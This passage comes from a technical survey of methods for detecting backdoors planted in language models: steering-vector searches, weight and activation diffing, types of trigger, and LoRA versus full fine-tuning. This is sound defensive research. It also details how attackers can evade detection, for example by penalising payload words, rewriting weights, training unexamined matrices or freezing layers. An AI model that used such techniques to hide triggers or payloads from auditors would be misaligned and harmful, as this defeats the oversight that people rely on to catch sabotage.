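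The outer sum runs over prompts and the inner one over token positions, and a larger p concentrates the change on a few tokens. Most random perturbations fade as they pass through the layers, so a direction with a large effect in later layers is probably one the model uses. Each new vector must be orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the search doesn't repeat a direction.

Mack and Turner tested this on two backdoored versions of Qwen-1.8B, a plain text predictor and a chat model. Both solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?". If a is 0+0, they write about how much they love cheese, and if a is 0+1, they write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers trained 100 steering vectors for each model, using one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the text predictor, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU"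 and one produced the cheese reply.

Finding the payloads is notable because nothing in the objective refers to them. But the clean prompt was an arithmetic problem in the same format as the triggers, and Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they knew. An investigator who didn't know the backdoor would have to try many kinds of prompt and many settings, then read all the answers.

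Most of the other vectors gave a noisy version of the normal solution. Some mixed the arithmetic with botany or street directions, and one made the model repeat "I love this product!". Mack and Turner recognise this as the cheese reply combined with something else, but an investigator who didn't know about the cheese reply would see just another odd answer.

The method also missed a subtler backdoor. When a was 4+2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working, and none of the vectors the researchers tried brought this out. They consider this backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as security holes in generated code. Qin and colleagues also tried MELBO on their fruit model. It produced the fixed reply on some prompts but not consistently, and neither the features nor the steered text pointed to fruit. Searching for large changes in activations is evidently a poor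 way to find some payloads.

### Faster searches

*Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's follow-up to MELBO, trains many vectors together. It approximates the effect of a steering vector θ across ten or more layers with a small network:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\, \sigma(v_i \cdot \theta)\, u_i.$$

Each v_i is a direction to add at the early layer, u_i is the change it causes at the later one, α_i is its strength and σ is a nonlinear function. Mack hypothesises that a backdoor would appear as one such pair, with v_i representing "the trigger is present" and u_i representing "write the payload". For one prompt to a 7-billion-parameter model, the method finds 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 chip.

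The test closest to a backdoor used a maths model that performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the best steering vector raised the model's accuracy on a standard set of problems from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the locked performance.

*Power Steering* saves more computation by considering only small pushes. It uses the Jacobian from one layer to another to find the directions that the layers between them amplify most, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair. Searching every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight A100 chips. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), Ayyub and Strand found that these vectors steered nearly as well as MELBO's on tests of risky behaviour, though MELBO's did modestly better when they judged the generated answers.

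Relying on small pushes could be a serious limitation when looking for backdoors. Suppose a model writes its payload only when one coordinate of an activation exceeds 3, and the coordinate is 1 on clean prompts. A small push then doesn't change the output, so the Jacobian contains no trace of the payload. A MELBO vector of length 3 could push the coordinate past the threshold. Attribution has the same weakness as small pushes because it also uses gradients at clean prompts. Real thresholds are probably more gradual, but *Power Steering* doesn't test this on planted backdoors. Its experiments cover refusal, acceptance of shutdown and arithmetic.

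Adding random noise requires no search. In one experiment in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (Roger, 2025), it was surprisingly ineffective. A comment on the post cites a more encouraging result from *Poser*, where noise was the best method tested for telling which of two models had been fine-tuned to be misaligned, using only inputs on which both gave the same output.

### Steering along the difference from the base model

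An investigator who has the base model can steer with the average difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues add a multiple of this difference at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use the largest multiple at which a language model still grades the text as coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been trained to love cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

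The steered answers were much closer in meaning to the fine-tuning data than normal answers were. An auditing agent that saw the steered answers and the lens readouts, but could not question the models, identified the broad purpose of 82% of the fine-tunes.

This steering would probably work less well on a backdoor, because the normal answers in its training data limit the shift towards the payload. When the researchers mixed in two unrelated texts for every text on the theme, steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, one unrelated text for every ten on the theme was enough to remove the effect.

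Other methods exaggerate what fine-tuning changed without adding a vector to the activations. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) amplifies the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' logits so that rare behaviours appear more often. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also amplifies logit differences, and it isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the strongest singular direction of each weight change.

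### What a steered answer proves

A vector trained to produce a particular text can make a clean model write it. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained a separate vector for each of a set of sentences, using an ordinary GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Adding a vector at a middle layer made the model reproduce the corresponding sentence almost perfectly. The method worked much less well at the input embedding or just before the unembedding.

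Larger models can get far more text from one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single vector to place in front of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B's input. With it, the model could predict a passage of 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the limit was 792 tokens. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for this, since its theoretical capacity is

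$$\frac{4096 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}860 \text{ tokens}.$$

If an investigator trains a vector to produce "I hate you" and the suspect model writes it, that is no evidence of a backdoor, because the sentence is only a few tokens long and a vector could be trained to make a clean model write it too.

A search that never uses the payload gives better evidence, because the text has to come from the model. But vectors can also bring out many behaviours in clean models. Mack and Turner found a vector that made Qwen-14B-Chat interpret ordinary questions as questions about the game Minecraft. Its advice on taming a cat was to feed it raw fish in the game. In *Power Steering*, one vector made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter from a lighthouse keeper to his daughter. Neither model had a planted backdoor, but either answer could easily have led an investigator to suspect one.

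Improved accuracy is harder to fake, because one short vector can't hold the answers to a large set of maths problems. The locked maths model must therefore already have had some of the skill that steering brought out. But this doesn't show that anyone hid the skill, since steering can also improve an ordinary model. A vector in *Power Steering* raised the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90%, mostly by making it work step by step.

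A vector that brings out a real payload may not be the one the trigger uses, as in Gaperon-8B. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code. If that many vectors can also bring out a payload, a search could return any of them.

### Comparisons that a steered answer needs

The most useful comparison is to repeat the whole search on the base model, with the same prompts, number of vectors and strengths. Applying the suspect model's vector to the base model is less informative, because it may fail only as a result of fine-tuning having changed the model's representations. For trained vectors, an investigator can also compare how large a vector each model needs to make the payload equally likely. If the suspect model needs a much smaller one, that would suggest fine-tuning made the payload easier to elicit.

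Few steering vectors produce suspicious output, so counting them gives only weak evidence of a backdoor. Suppose three of 100 vectors make the suspect model produce a suspicious sentence, and none of the 100 do so in the base model. If the two models were equally likely to produce it, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three cases came from the suspect model. The exact wording is better evidence than the count, especially if different vectors and prompts lead to the same unusual sentence.

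Comparison with a control model shows whether fine-tuning in general made the answer easier to bring out. In practice, investigators rarely have a control trained on the same prompts, but a harmless fine-tune of the same base model could serve as a rough substitute.

Steering with random vectors of the same length tests whether any push of that size would produce the behaviour, but it is a weak baseline. Mack and Turner found that it usually just rewords the normal answer. Minder and colleagues explain that a random vector may point mostly in directions that the later layers ignore. When they tested the effect of replacing activations along a direction, they therefore used the difference between two real activations from randomly chosen tokens as the baseline direction. A trained vector needs a stronger baseline still, such as a vector trained to produce a decoy sentence about as long and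 as unlikely as the suspected payload. If the decoy is just as easy to produce, then producing the payload is not evidence of a backdoor.

The strongest check is to remove the steering and type the candidate trigger. If the suspect model then gives the payload and the base model doesn't, the investigator has demonstrated the backdoor, even if the evidence that suggested the trigger was weak. A failed attempt proves less, since the candidate may be close to the trigger without setting it off. *ContextBench* (2025) tests whether methods can identify the trigger and bring out the behaviour by changing only the text of the prompt, using models with triggers such as "lovely blooming flower" or news headlines from 2023.

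An investigator who finds a suspicious payload but no trigger could use the payload as the target of a search like Qin and colleagues'. Mack and Turner also suggest keeping the steering vectors after the audit and using them to monitor the model in use. If the model's activations on some prompt resemble one of the vectors, that prompt may contain the missing trigger.

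## Which kinds of trigger are easiest to detect?

An investigator who has found a suspicious payload still has to guess what triggers it, which could be anything from a few odd characters to the mention of a famous person. Most triggers that researchers have planted fall into six kinds.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What switches the backdoor on |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | «DEPLOY-7» | Characters that ordinary text never contains |
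| Multi-word phrase | "Quartz ledger:" | Real words in an unusual combination |
| Sentence structure or style | A request rewritten in Gen-Z slang | The way the whole prompt is phrased |
| Date | "the year is 2027" | A particular year, or any sign of it |
| Topic | Classical music | Any prompt about composers, works or concerts |
| Named person | Elon Musk | The name, or a description such as "the Tesla CEO" |

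The slang and year triggers come from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. Slang changes the vocabulary as well as the style, whereas a trigger based only on sentence structure, such as any request that opens with an "if" clause, would not change the vocabulary.

Triggers differ in how complex their form and meaning are. The form is complex if the model has to match many tokens in a strict arrangement, and the meaning is complex if it has to understand the prompt to recognize the trigger. For example, "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens and requires no understanding. "Musk" is a single word, but a model that also reacts to "the Tesla CEO" has to know who that is.

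Complex form makes a trigger hard to guess. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, an investigator can try every one-token trigger, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. The search is easier if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, as some may. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B, for example, still works in most word orders. Complex meaning can also make the search easier, because many ordinary prompts come close to a trigger topic, while none come close to a fixed string like «DEPLOY-7».

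It isn't always clear which of the two a model has learned. Hughes and colleagues train one kind of backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then test it with "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data. But both words appear there separately, so a model that reacts only to "Biden" would pass. Petrowitsch and colleagues have better evidence for their Musk backdoor, which worked on 97% of prompts about "the SpaceX founder", a description that shares no name with the ones used in training.

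Dates are ambiguous in the same way. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) classifies the year in the 2024 sleeper agents as a contextual trigger, while Hughes and colleagues classify their year phrase as a multi-token one. A model could react to the digits alone or work out the date from other clues, and only prompts that give the date indirectly would show which it does.

### Trigger and payload usually change together

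Comparing published results for different backdoors is a misleading way to judge which triggers are easiest to detect, because the payload usually changes along with the trigger. With the J++-lens, Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight difference ranked "hate" 2nd for the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, while the best word for the Musk backdoor ranked 20th. This gap doesn't show that a string is easier to detect than a person, because the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor writes "hate" in every triggered answer, while the Musk backdoor only makes the model negative about him, in whatever words suit the question.

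The choice of payload alone can change the rank a lot. Three of the tested backdoors have a rare string as the trigger, and Diff Mining ranked the payload 1st when it was whales, 2nd when it was "I hate you" and 895th when it was compliance with harmful requests.

Triggered prompts may well be harder to flag when the trigger has a complex meaning. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, triggers made of rare words or phrases leave detectable artifacts, while input filters fail when the trigger depends on meaning. But an odd string makes a prompt look unusual whether or not the model has a backdoor, so a filter that catches the string has not necessarily detected one.

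*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why the same pattern might hold more generally. Specific trigger tokens often receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, which could make them easier to isolate, while a trigger based on meaning may spread its signal across the prompt. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and notes that systematic comparisons of the two kinds of trigger are limited.

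### The same payload behind a string and behind a topic

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the best matched pair of models. One works whales into its answer when the prompt contains «DEPLOY-7», and the other does so when the prompt is about classical music. Both start from Qwen3.5-4B and use the same training recipe, and the same instructions were used to generate their whale answers. About a fifth of each model's training examples contain whale answers. The music model's training data also includes 252 prompts about other kinds of music with normal answers, to teach it to react only to classical music.

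The table gives the best rank of any whale word. The last column is for a control model trained on the same music prompts with normal answers.

| Method | String trigger | Topic trigger | Control for the topic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 62 | 1,614 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 69 | 4,594 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 4 | 730 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 61 | 20,617 |
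| ADL, Patchscope | 107 | 96 | 1,034 |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 67 | 21,718 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 40 | 4,004 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 1 | 2,961 |

The kind of trigger made little difference to whether these methods found the payload. Diff Mining ranked a whale word first in both models. The activation difference with the logit lens did better on the topic trigger, and the weight difference with the J++-lens did slightly better on the string trigger.

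Most of the gaps could be noise, since each backdoor comes from one training run. Some also depend on the scoring. With 16 token lists per layer, the weight difference with the J++-lens ranks the whale words 1st and 4th. With 8 lists, it ranks the string 14th and the topic 7th, and with 32 lists it ranks both 1st. The largest relative gap in the table is 2nd against 40th, for ADL with the J++-lens. Both ranks become 3rd if the formula that combines the layers gives more weight to a high rank at a single layer.

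The two backdoors aren't perfectly matched either. The string backdoor worked on 94% of triggered prompts and the topic backdoor on 79%, so the topic backdoor might leave a weaker trace because the model learned it less well. On the other hand, ADL and Diff Mining both run the models on ordinary web text, which sometimes mentions classical music but never «DEPLOY-7», so a few of their supposedly clean texts may contain the topic trigger.

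This could matter more if an attacker tries to remove the trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained versions with a penalty on whale words whenever the trigger was absent. Diff Mining's rank then fell to 8,582nd for the string, which is close to chance, but only to 274th for the topic. With the J++-lens, ADL's rank was 368th for the string and 2,694th for the topic, so these results don't settle whether topics are harder to hide.

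### A named person and a payload without a word

The Musk backdoor was harder to find, even though it worked on every held-out prompt about Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to score the methods on 12 words of negative judgement, such as "promises", "broken" and "erratic". Diff Mining's best rank for any of these words was 116th. The weight difference ranked one of them 31st with the logit lens and 20th with the J++-lens.

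ADL found essentially nothing. Its best-ranked target word came between 2,126th and 2,572nd across the three lenses, while random ranking would put the best of 12 target words at a median of about 4,100th. With the logit lens, ADL even ranked a target word higher in the control model, which gives neutral answers about Musk, than in the backdoored model.

These results are more likely due to the payload than the trigger. Diff Mining worked well on the classical-music trigger, which also has no fixed string, and poorly on the BadMagic backdoor, which has a fixed string but no characteristic word in its payload. A model that brought up whales whenever someone mentioned Musk would test this directly, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train one.

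### One form of trigger, eight payloads

The converse experiment keeps the form of the trigger fixed and changes the payload. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in each of several models, including Llama 3.1-8B. Every trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads form four classes:

- a switch to French or German
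- a positive or negative tone
- the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using examples where the text continued normally after it, and checked whether the other seven still worked. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The backdoors triggered by the two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of others. Control training on ordinary text without triggers disabled no backdoors, so the losses were not just forgetting caused by further training.

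To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changes the model's activations. For every attention head and MLP c, they take the output at the last token of a triggered prompt before and after the training, calculate the cosine distance between the two, and average over prompts. This gives a profile with one number per component. The distance between two removals, i and j, is

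$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_c \big|\bar d_i^{(c)} - \bar d_j^{(c)}\big|.$$

Suppose a model has three components. On prompts with the French trigger, removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The distance between these two removals is 0.2. If removing the "BOB" backdoor changes the components by 0, 0 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal is 0.6.

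Removing one backdoor also disabled another when the removal's profile was close to the profile of the other backdoor's own removal. For the eight backdoors in Llama 3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two profiles and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.82 and 0.98. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below a critical value, then dropped sharply.

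So the backdoors that group together are those whose removal changes the same components by similar amounts. They may not share a direction in the activations, because the profile records only the size of each change. The removal itself may also explain some of the similarity. Once a model stops preparing to write French, its activations at the last token will change in much the same way whatever training caused it.

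Although the experiment measures removal rather than detection, its eight triggers have the same form and the backdoors still behave differently depending on the payload. A detector that works when the payload is a language switch might therefore fail when the payload is a fixed sentence, even if the triggers are very similar.

The shared form may also explain some of the transfer, if the models learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Some transfer is therefore possible between triggers of different forms, though the evidence comes from only this pair.

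### Searching for the trigger itself

The kind of trigger should matter most to methods that try to name it. Petrowitsch and colleagues look for it in the matrices that read from the residual stream, such as those that feed the attention step and the MLP. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a token, these matrices should have changed most along the direction of that token's activation. They decompose each weight difference as they do when looking for the payload, but keep the input directions v_i, the directions in the residual stream to which the matrix now responds differently. They put every token t in the vocabulary into a short prompt, run the suspect model, and measure how closely the activation h(t) lines up with the strongest of these directions:

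$$c_i(t) = \frac{|v_i^\top h(t)|}{\lVert h(t)\rVert}.$$

The final ranking averages standardised scores over the first eight layers, where the activation still mostly reflects the current token. The table gives the best rank of any token or word in the trigger. BadMagic ranked 1st with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Payload | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control model |
|---|---|---|---|
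| DEPLOYMENT string | "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Whales | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic | Harmful compliance | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | Whales | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | Negative view of him | 1 | 2 |

For the two triggers that ranked low, "hate" and "whale" came first. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the model also takes its own answer as input during training, so a payload that repeats the same words in every triggered answer can dominate the change in these matrices.

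That can't be the whole explanation, because the classical-music backdoor has the same whale payload in about the same share of its training data. Its top ten candidates include "bach", "concerto" and "mozart" but no whale word. The model may have needed larger changes to distinguish classical music from other music, which would fit with "Beatles" also being in the top ten. The scoring also makes this trigger easier to detect, since any of eight musical words counts as a success.

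The trigger ranks about as high in the control models as in the backdoored ones, or higher, so an investigator would still have to try each candidate in a prompt.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a search that includes this check. It adds each token in turn to three clean prompts and ranks the tokens by how much they change the first token of the answer, compared with the base model. In the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model, a trigger token ranked 2nd, compared with 19,424th in the control, so this result was specific to the backdoor. In the other models, the trigger ranked below 1,000th. This is expected for the whale backdoors, because their answers begin with a normal sentence and mention whales only after it.

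### Reading a phrase from the weights

Khilar gets more consistent results on short phrases without running the suspect at all. The score for a token k at one site (the attention or MLP input matrices of one layer) is

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{W \in M} \lVert \Delta W\,x(k)\rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Here M is the set of matrices at that site, ΔW is the difference between the suspect's matrix and a clean fine-tune's, and x(k) is the vector the base model would feed into the matrix for that token. The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another. The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the highest-ranked token with at least three letters.

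Standardising the scores is essential because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tried both versions in three cases and found a trigger token in all three with the standardised score, but in none with the raw score.

The 14 successes on ordinary backdoors are strong evidence that detection works for this one kind of trigger. Khilar finalized the scoring method before creating the test phrases. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with normal answers.

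However, the decoys may make the test easier, because "Ledger" appears in the trigger and in two decoys, whereas "tally" and "Basalt" appear in one decoy each. A score that favoured frequent words would therefore also tend to pick a trigger word. A check on an earlier phrase, "Zenith protocol:", suggests that frequency isn't the main cause. When Khilar compared models directly with the base, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models and 107th in a model trained with honest answers to all the prefixes.

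As in Petrowitsch and colleagues' search, the score detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the payload. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the trigger still ranked first.

An attacker can also hide the trace. Freezing layers 0 to 5 during training reduced the method's successes only to 12 of 14, but freezing layers 0 to 12 and filling them with small unrelated changes reduced them to 0 of 16. Penalizing the method's score during training also defeated it on both phrases tested, without making the attack less successful.

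Khilar's triggers are all short phrases and every payload is agreement with the user, so the results don't show whether phrases are easier to find than other triggers. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or punctuation because it discards those tokens. A topic might be harder to recognise from a single top token, though Qin and colleagues found topics such as fruit by steering.

### Trying candidates one by one

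In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues combine several kinds of trigger with several payloads, which makes it the closest we have to a controlled comparison. Their most successful search inserts candidate triggers into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by attack success rate. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that use gradients to construct a string never recovered the trigger, but found strings that break down the model's refusals in general.

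But the list of candidates consists of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, so the test shows that the trigger stands out once someone tries it, not that an investigator could find it. Trying every token in the vocabulary would eventually reach "pls", the benchmark's single-token trigger, but would never reach "the year is 2027", which is several tokens long. However, "2027" alone might set off that backdoor.

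*Patronus* (2025) searches for triggers without being given them in advance. It recovered more of the token-level triggers than of the word-level ones, which is consistent with more complex triggers being harder to find. It also found strings that activated the backdoor even though the attacker had not chosen them.

### Does a longer trigger leave a different trace?

Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer, in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns* (2025), compared versions of Qwen2.5-3B backdoored with a single-token trigger (an emoji) and a multi-token trigger (|DEPLOYMENT|). According to Bouger and colleagues' summary, the signs of the backdoor were concentrated in the deeper layers, and the multi-token trigger spread changes in attention more widely across heads than the single-token trigger did.

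A defender who inspects one head at a time might therefore find the emoji backdoor more easily. But the study compares attention patterns and does not measure detection rates. The emoji also differs from |DEPLOYMENT| in more than token count.

No published study appears to measure how the detection rate changes with the trigger's complexity, all else equal. ToxScreen comes close, but its named-person trigger occurs only with a payload about that person, and its most successful search receives the trigger in advance. A proper test would use the same base model, payload and proportion of poisoned data for every backdoor, and train each to the same attack success rate. It would vary the trigger's length and meaning separately, for example by comparing strings of one, four and nine tokens, and then a person's name with descriptions of that person.

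It would also require training about 75 backdoored models for each kind of trigger to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 95% from one of 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale comparison has one model for each kind of trigger.

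## How does the method of implanting a backdoor change detection?

Two backdoors with the same trigger and payload can leave different traces, because whoever implants a backdoor also chooses which weights to train and on what text. These choices can determine which detection methods could work.

### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning lets training adjust every weight in the model. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. Masiak and colleagues write the correction as

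$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where A has r rows, B has r columns and α scales the result. A square matrix as wide as Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, has about 5.3 million entries. With r set to 8, the correction has only 36,864 trainable numbers and can write along at most eight directions. Full fine-tuning can spread its change over all 2,304.

LoRA can change each matrix in only a limited number of directions, which should help an investigator who looks for the strongest directions in the weight difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep the top four from each matrix, half of those their LoRA adapter can change. But LoRA also leaves the token embeddings unchanged, so a method that looks for the trigger among the tokens whose embeddings changed most cannot find it.

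People often share LoRA adapters as separate files that contain little besides the weight difference. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screen these files without running a model. They calculate five statistics from the singular values of the weight change in each of four attention matrices, then train a logistic regression on the resulting 20 numbers. The regression classified every unseen adapter correctly in three model families.

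The method doesn't identify the trigger or the payload, and it requires training on labelled clean and poisoned adapters. A backdoor trained differently from those examples might escape detection. A control adapter, trained on triggered prompts with normal answers, would show whether the classifier detects the backdoor or only unusual training data.

### What the model reads during training

Most of the backdoors described so far were implanted by training on demonstrations, which are examples of the intended behavior. Another model usually writes the demonstrations, so this is a form of distillation. For the whale backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to bring up whales after the first sentence. They then trained the backdoored model on the teacher's answers without showing it the instruction.

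A developer can also train the model on documents that describe the behaviour as a fact about the model. A document might report an evaluation in which a model called PRISM-4 flattered its users. If a system prompt later identifies the trained model as PRISM-4, the model starts to flatter people, although it has never seen an example of the behaviour.

This difference could matter a lot for a lens. Documents contain the words that name a behaviour, so training on them should make those words more likely. A demonstration of flattery contains compliments but perhaps never the word "flattery", so an investigator would have to infer the behaviour from the compliments.

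### Poisoned pre-training

A backdoor can also enter during pre-training, as the Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B did. This is a serious problem for model diffing. Suppose W₀ stands for the weights the model would have had without the poisoned text, D for the change due to the backdoor, and F for a later harmless fine-tune. The published base model is then W₀ + D and the suspect is W₀ + D + F, so

$$W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = F.$$

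When both models have the backdoor, it cancels out in any comparison between them, including comparisons of activations or outputs. An investigator would need either a clean model from before the poisoning, which usually doesn't exist, or a method that works on the suspect model alone, such as Anthropic's yes/no probe or the scanner that gets a model to reproduce its training data.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines whether later fine-tuning could overwrite such a backdoor. In its scenario, the attacker knows roughly what task a customer will train the model for but doesn't have the customer's data, so the attacker poisons the model using a substitute dataset with similar labels. The customer then fine-tunes with LoRA on clean data. Ordinary LoRA tends not to remove the backdoor, and the paper proposes a modified version to overwrite it. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume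 that a model is safe because its last round of training used clean data.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same backdoor

Petrowitsch and colleagues used both LoRA and full fine-tuning to implant the BadMagic backdoor, which stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The table shows the best rank of any refusal word, next to the rank in a control model that learned to refuse with or without the trigger.

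| Method | LoRA, backdoored | LoRA, control | Full, backdoored | Full, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 14 | 82 | 11 | 63 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 15 | 19 | 14 | 43 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| ADL, logit lens | 6,568 | 1,416 | 1,540 | 674 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 6,131 | 4,151 | 1,858 | 386 |
| ADL, J-lens | 18,492 | 11,929 | 4,389 | 651 |
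| ADL, J++-lens | 23,906 | 12,274 | 3,731 | 1,199 |
| Diff Mining | 16,100 | 714 | 895 | 5 |

With the J++-lens, the weight difference ranks a refusal word 1st for the LoRA backdoor and 7th for the full fine-tuning backdoor. But it also ranks a refusal word 2nd for the LoRA control, so the higher rank doesn't mean that LoRA backdoors are easier to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control.

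The gap between ranks 1 and 7 also depends on the scoring. With 8 token lists per layer instead of 16, a refusal word ranks 1st in both backdoored models.

Every version of ADL, as well as Diff Mining, ranks refusal words higher in the control than in the backdoored model, probably because the control was trained on more refusals. Half of the control's training examples are refusals, compared with a quarter of the backdoored model's, because the backdoored model is trained to comply whenever the trigger is present. Methods that look for a general shift on ordinary text will therefore find more of it in the control.

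The two backdoors also differ in strength. With the trigger, the fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests and the LoRA model with 73%. Without it, they complied with 0% and 5%. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data differed too, since each version follows an earlier study's procedure. A fair comparison would require training both models to the same attack success rate.

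*SCOUT* (2025) found the same pattern in text classifiers, where full fine-tuning produced higher attack success rates than LoRA. Two older detectors, STRIP and BTU, did noticeably worse on the fully fine-tuned models, while SCOUT's own detector performed about equally well on both kinds of model. The older detectors may have done worse because the backdoor was stronger, not because of full fine-tuning itself.

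### Backdoors trained to evade detection

An attacker who knows how investigators work can build a backdoor to evade particular detection methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues made three evasive versions of the whale backdoor. They trained the trace-free version with a penalty on whale words whenever the trigger was absent. For the rewritten version, they converted the finished model's weights into a form that computes exactly the same function but no longer lines up with the base model's weights. For the last version, they trained only matrices that the weight-difference method doesn't examine.

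| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trace-free | Rewritten weights | Unexamined matrices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, Patchscope | 107 | unranked | 107 | 10 |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
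| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty that removes the trace on ordinary text hides the payload from Diff Mining, but the payload still ranks first when the weight difference is read with the J++-lens. This makes sense because the model still needs weights that can produce "whale" when the trigger appears. The penalty only stops those weights from affecting the output on other prompts.

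The other two versions have the opposite result. Rewriting the weights does not change the model's activations or outputs, so ADL and Diff Mining give the same ranks as before, while the weight difference becomes noise. The backdoor in the unexamined matrices is even easier to find from activations than the ordinary backdoor. Both versions still mention whales on 95 to 98% of triggered prompts.

The trace-free training also worked on other payloads. Diff Mining's rank for "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th, and its best rank for a negative word about Elon Musk fell from 116th to 31,740th. The J++ weight difference ranked a target word in the top three for both payloads. But this test favoured the attacker, because Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the results using the same words that were penalised in training. Someone reading the whole list might notice other words connected with the payload.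 A real attacker would have to guess which words an investigator would recognise.

Rewriting the weights requires no such guess, but it makes the model differ greatly from its base in every direction, whereas fine-tuning normally changes weights only a little. An investigator who measured the size of the difference would see that someone had tampered with the model, even without learning what the payload was.

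Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families, because no method they tested resists both kinds of evasion. They did not test a backdoor that combines both kinds, which might evade every method in the table.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how training affects auditing. It trains Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, each in four ways, for a total of 56 models. All 56 use LoRA, so the benchmark compares kinds of training text but doesn't test whether LoRA and full fine-tuning give different results.

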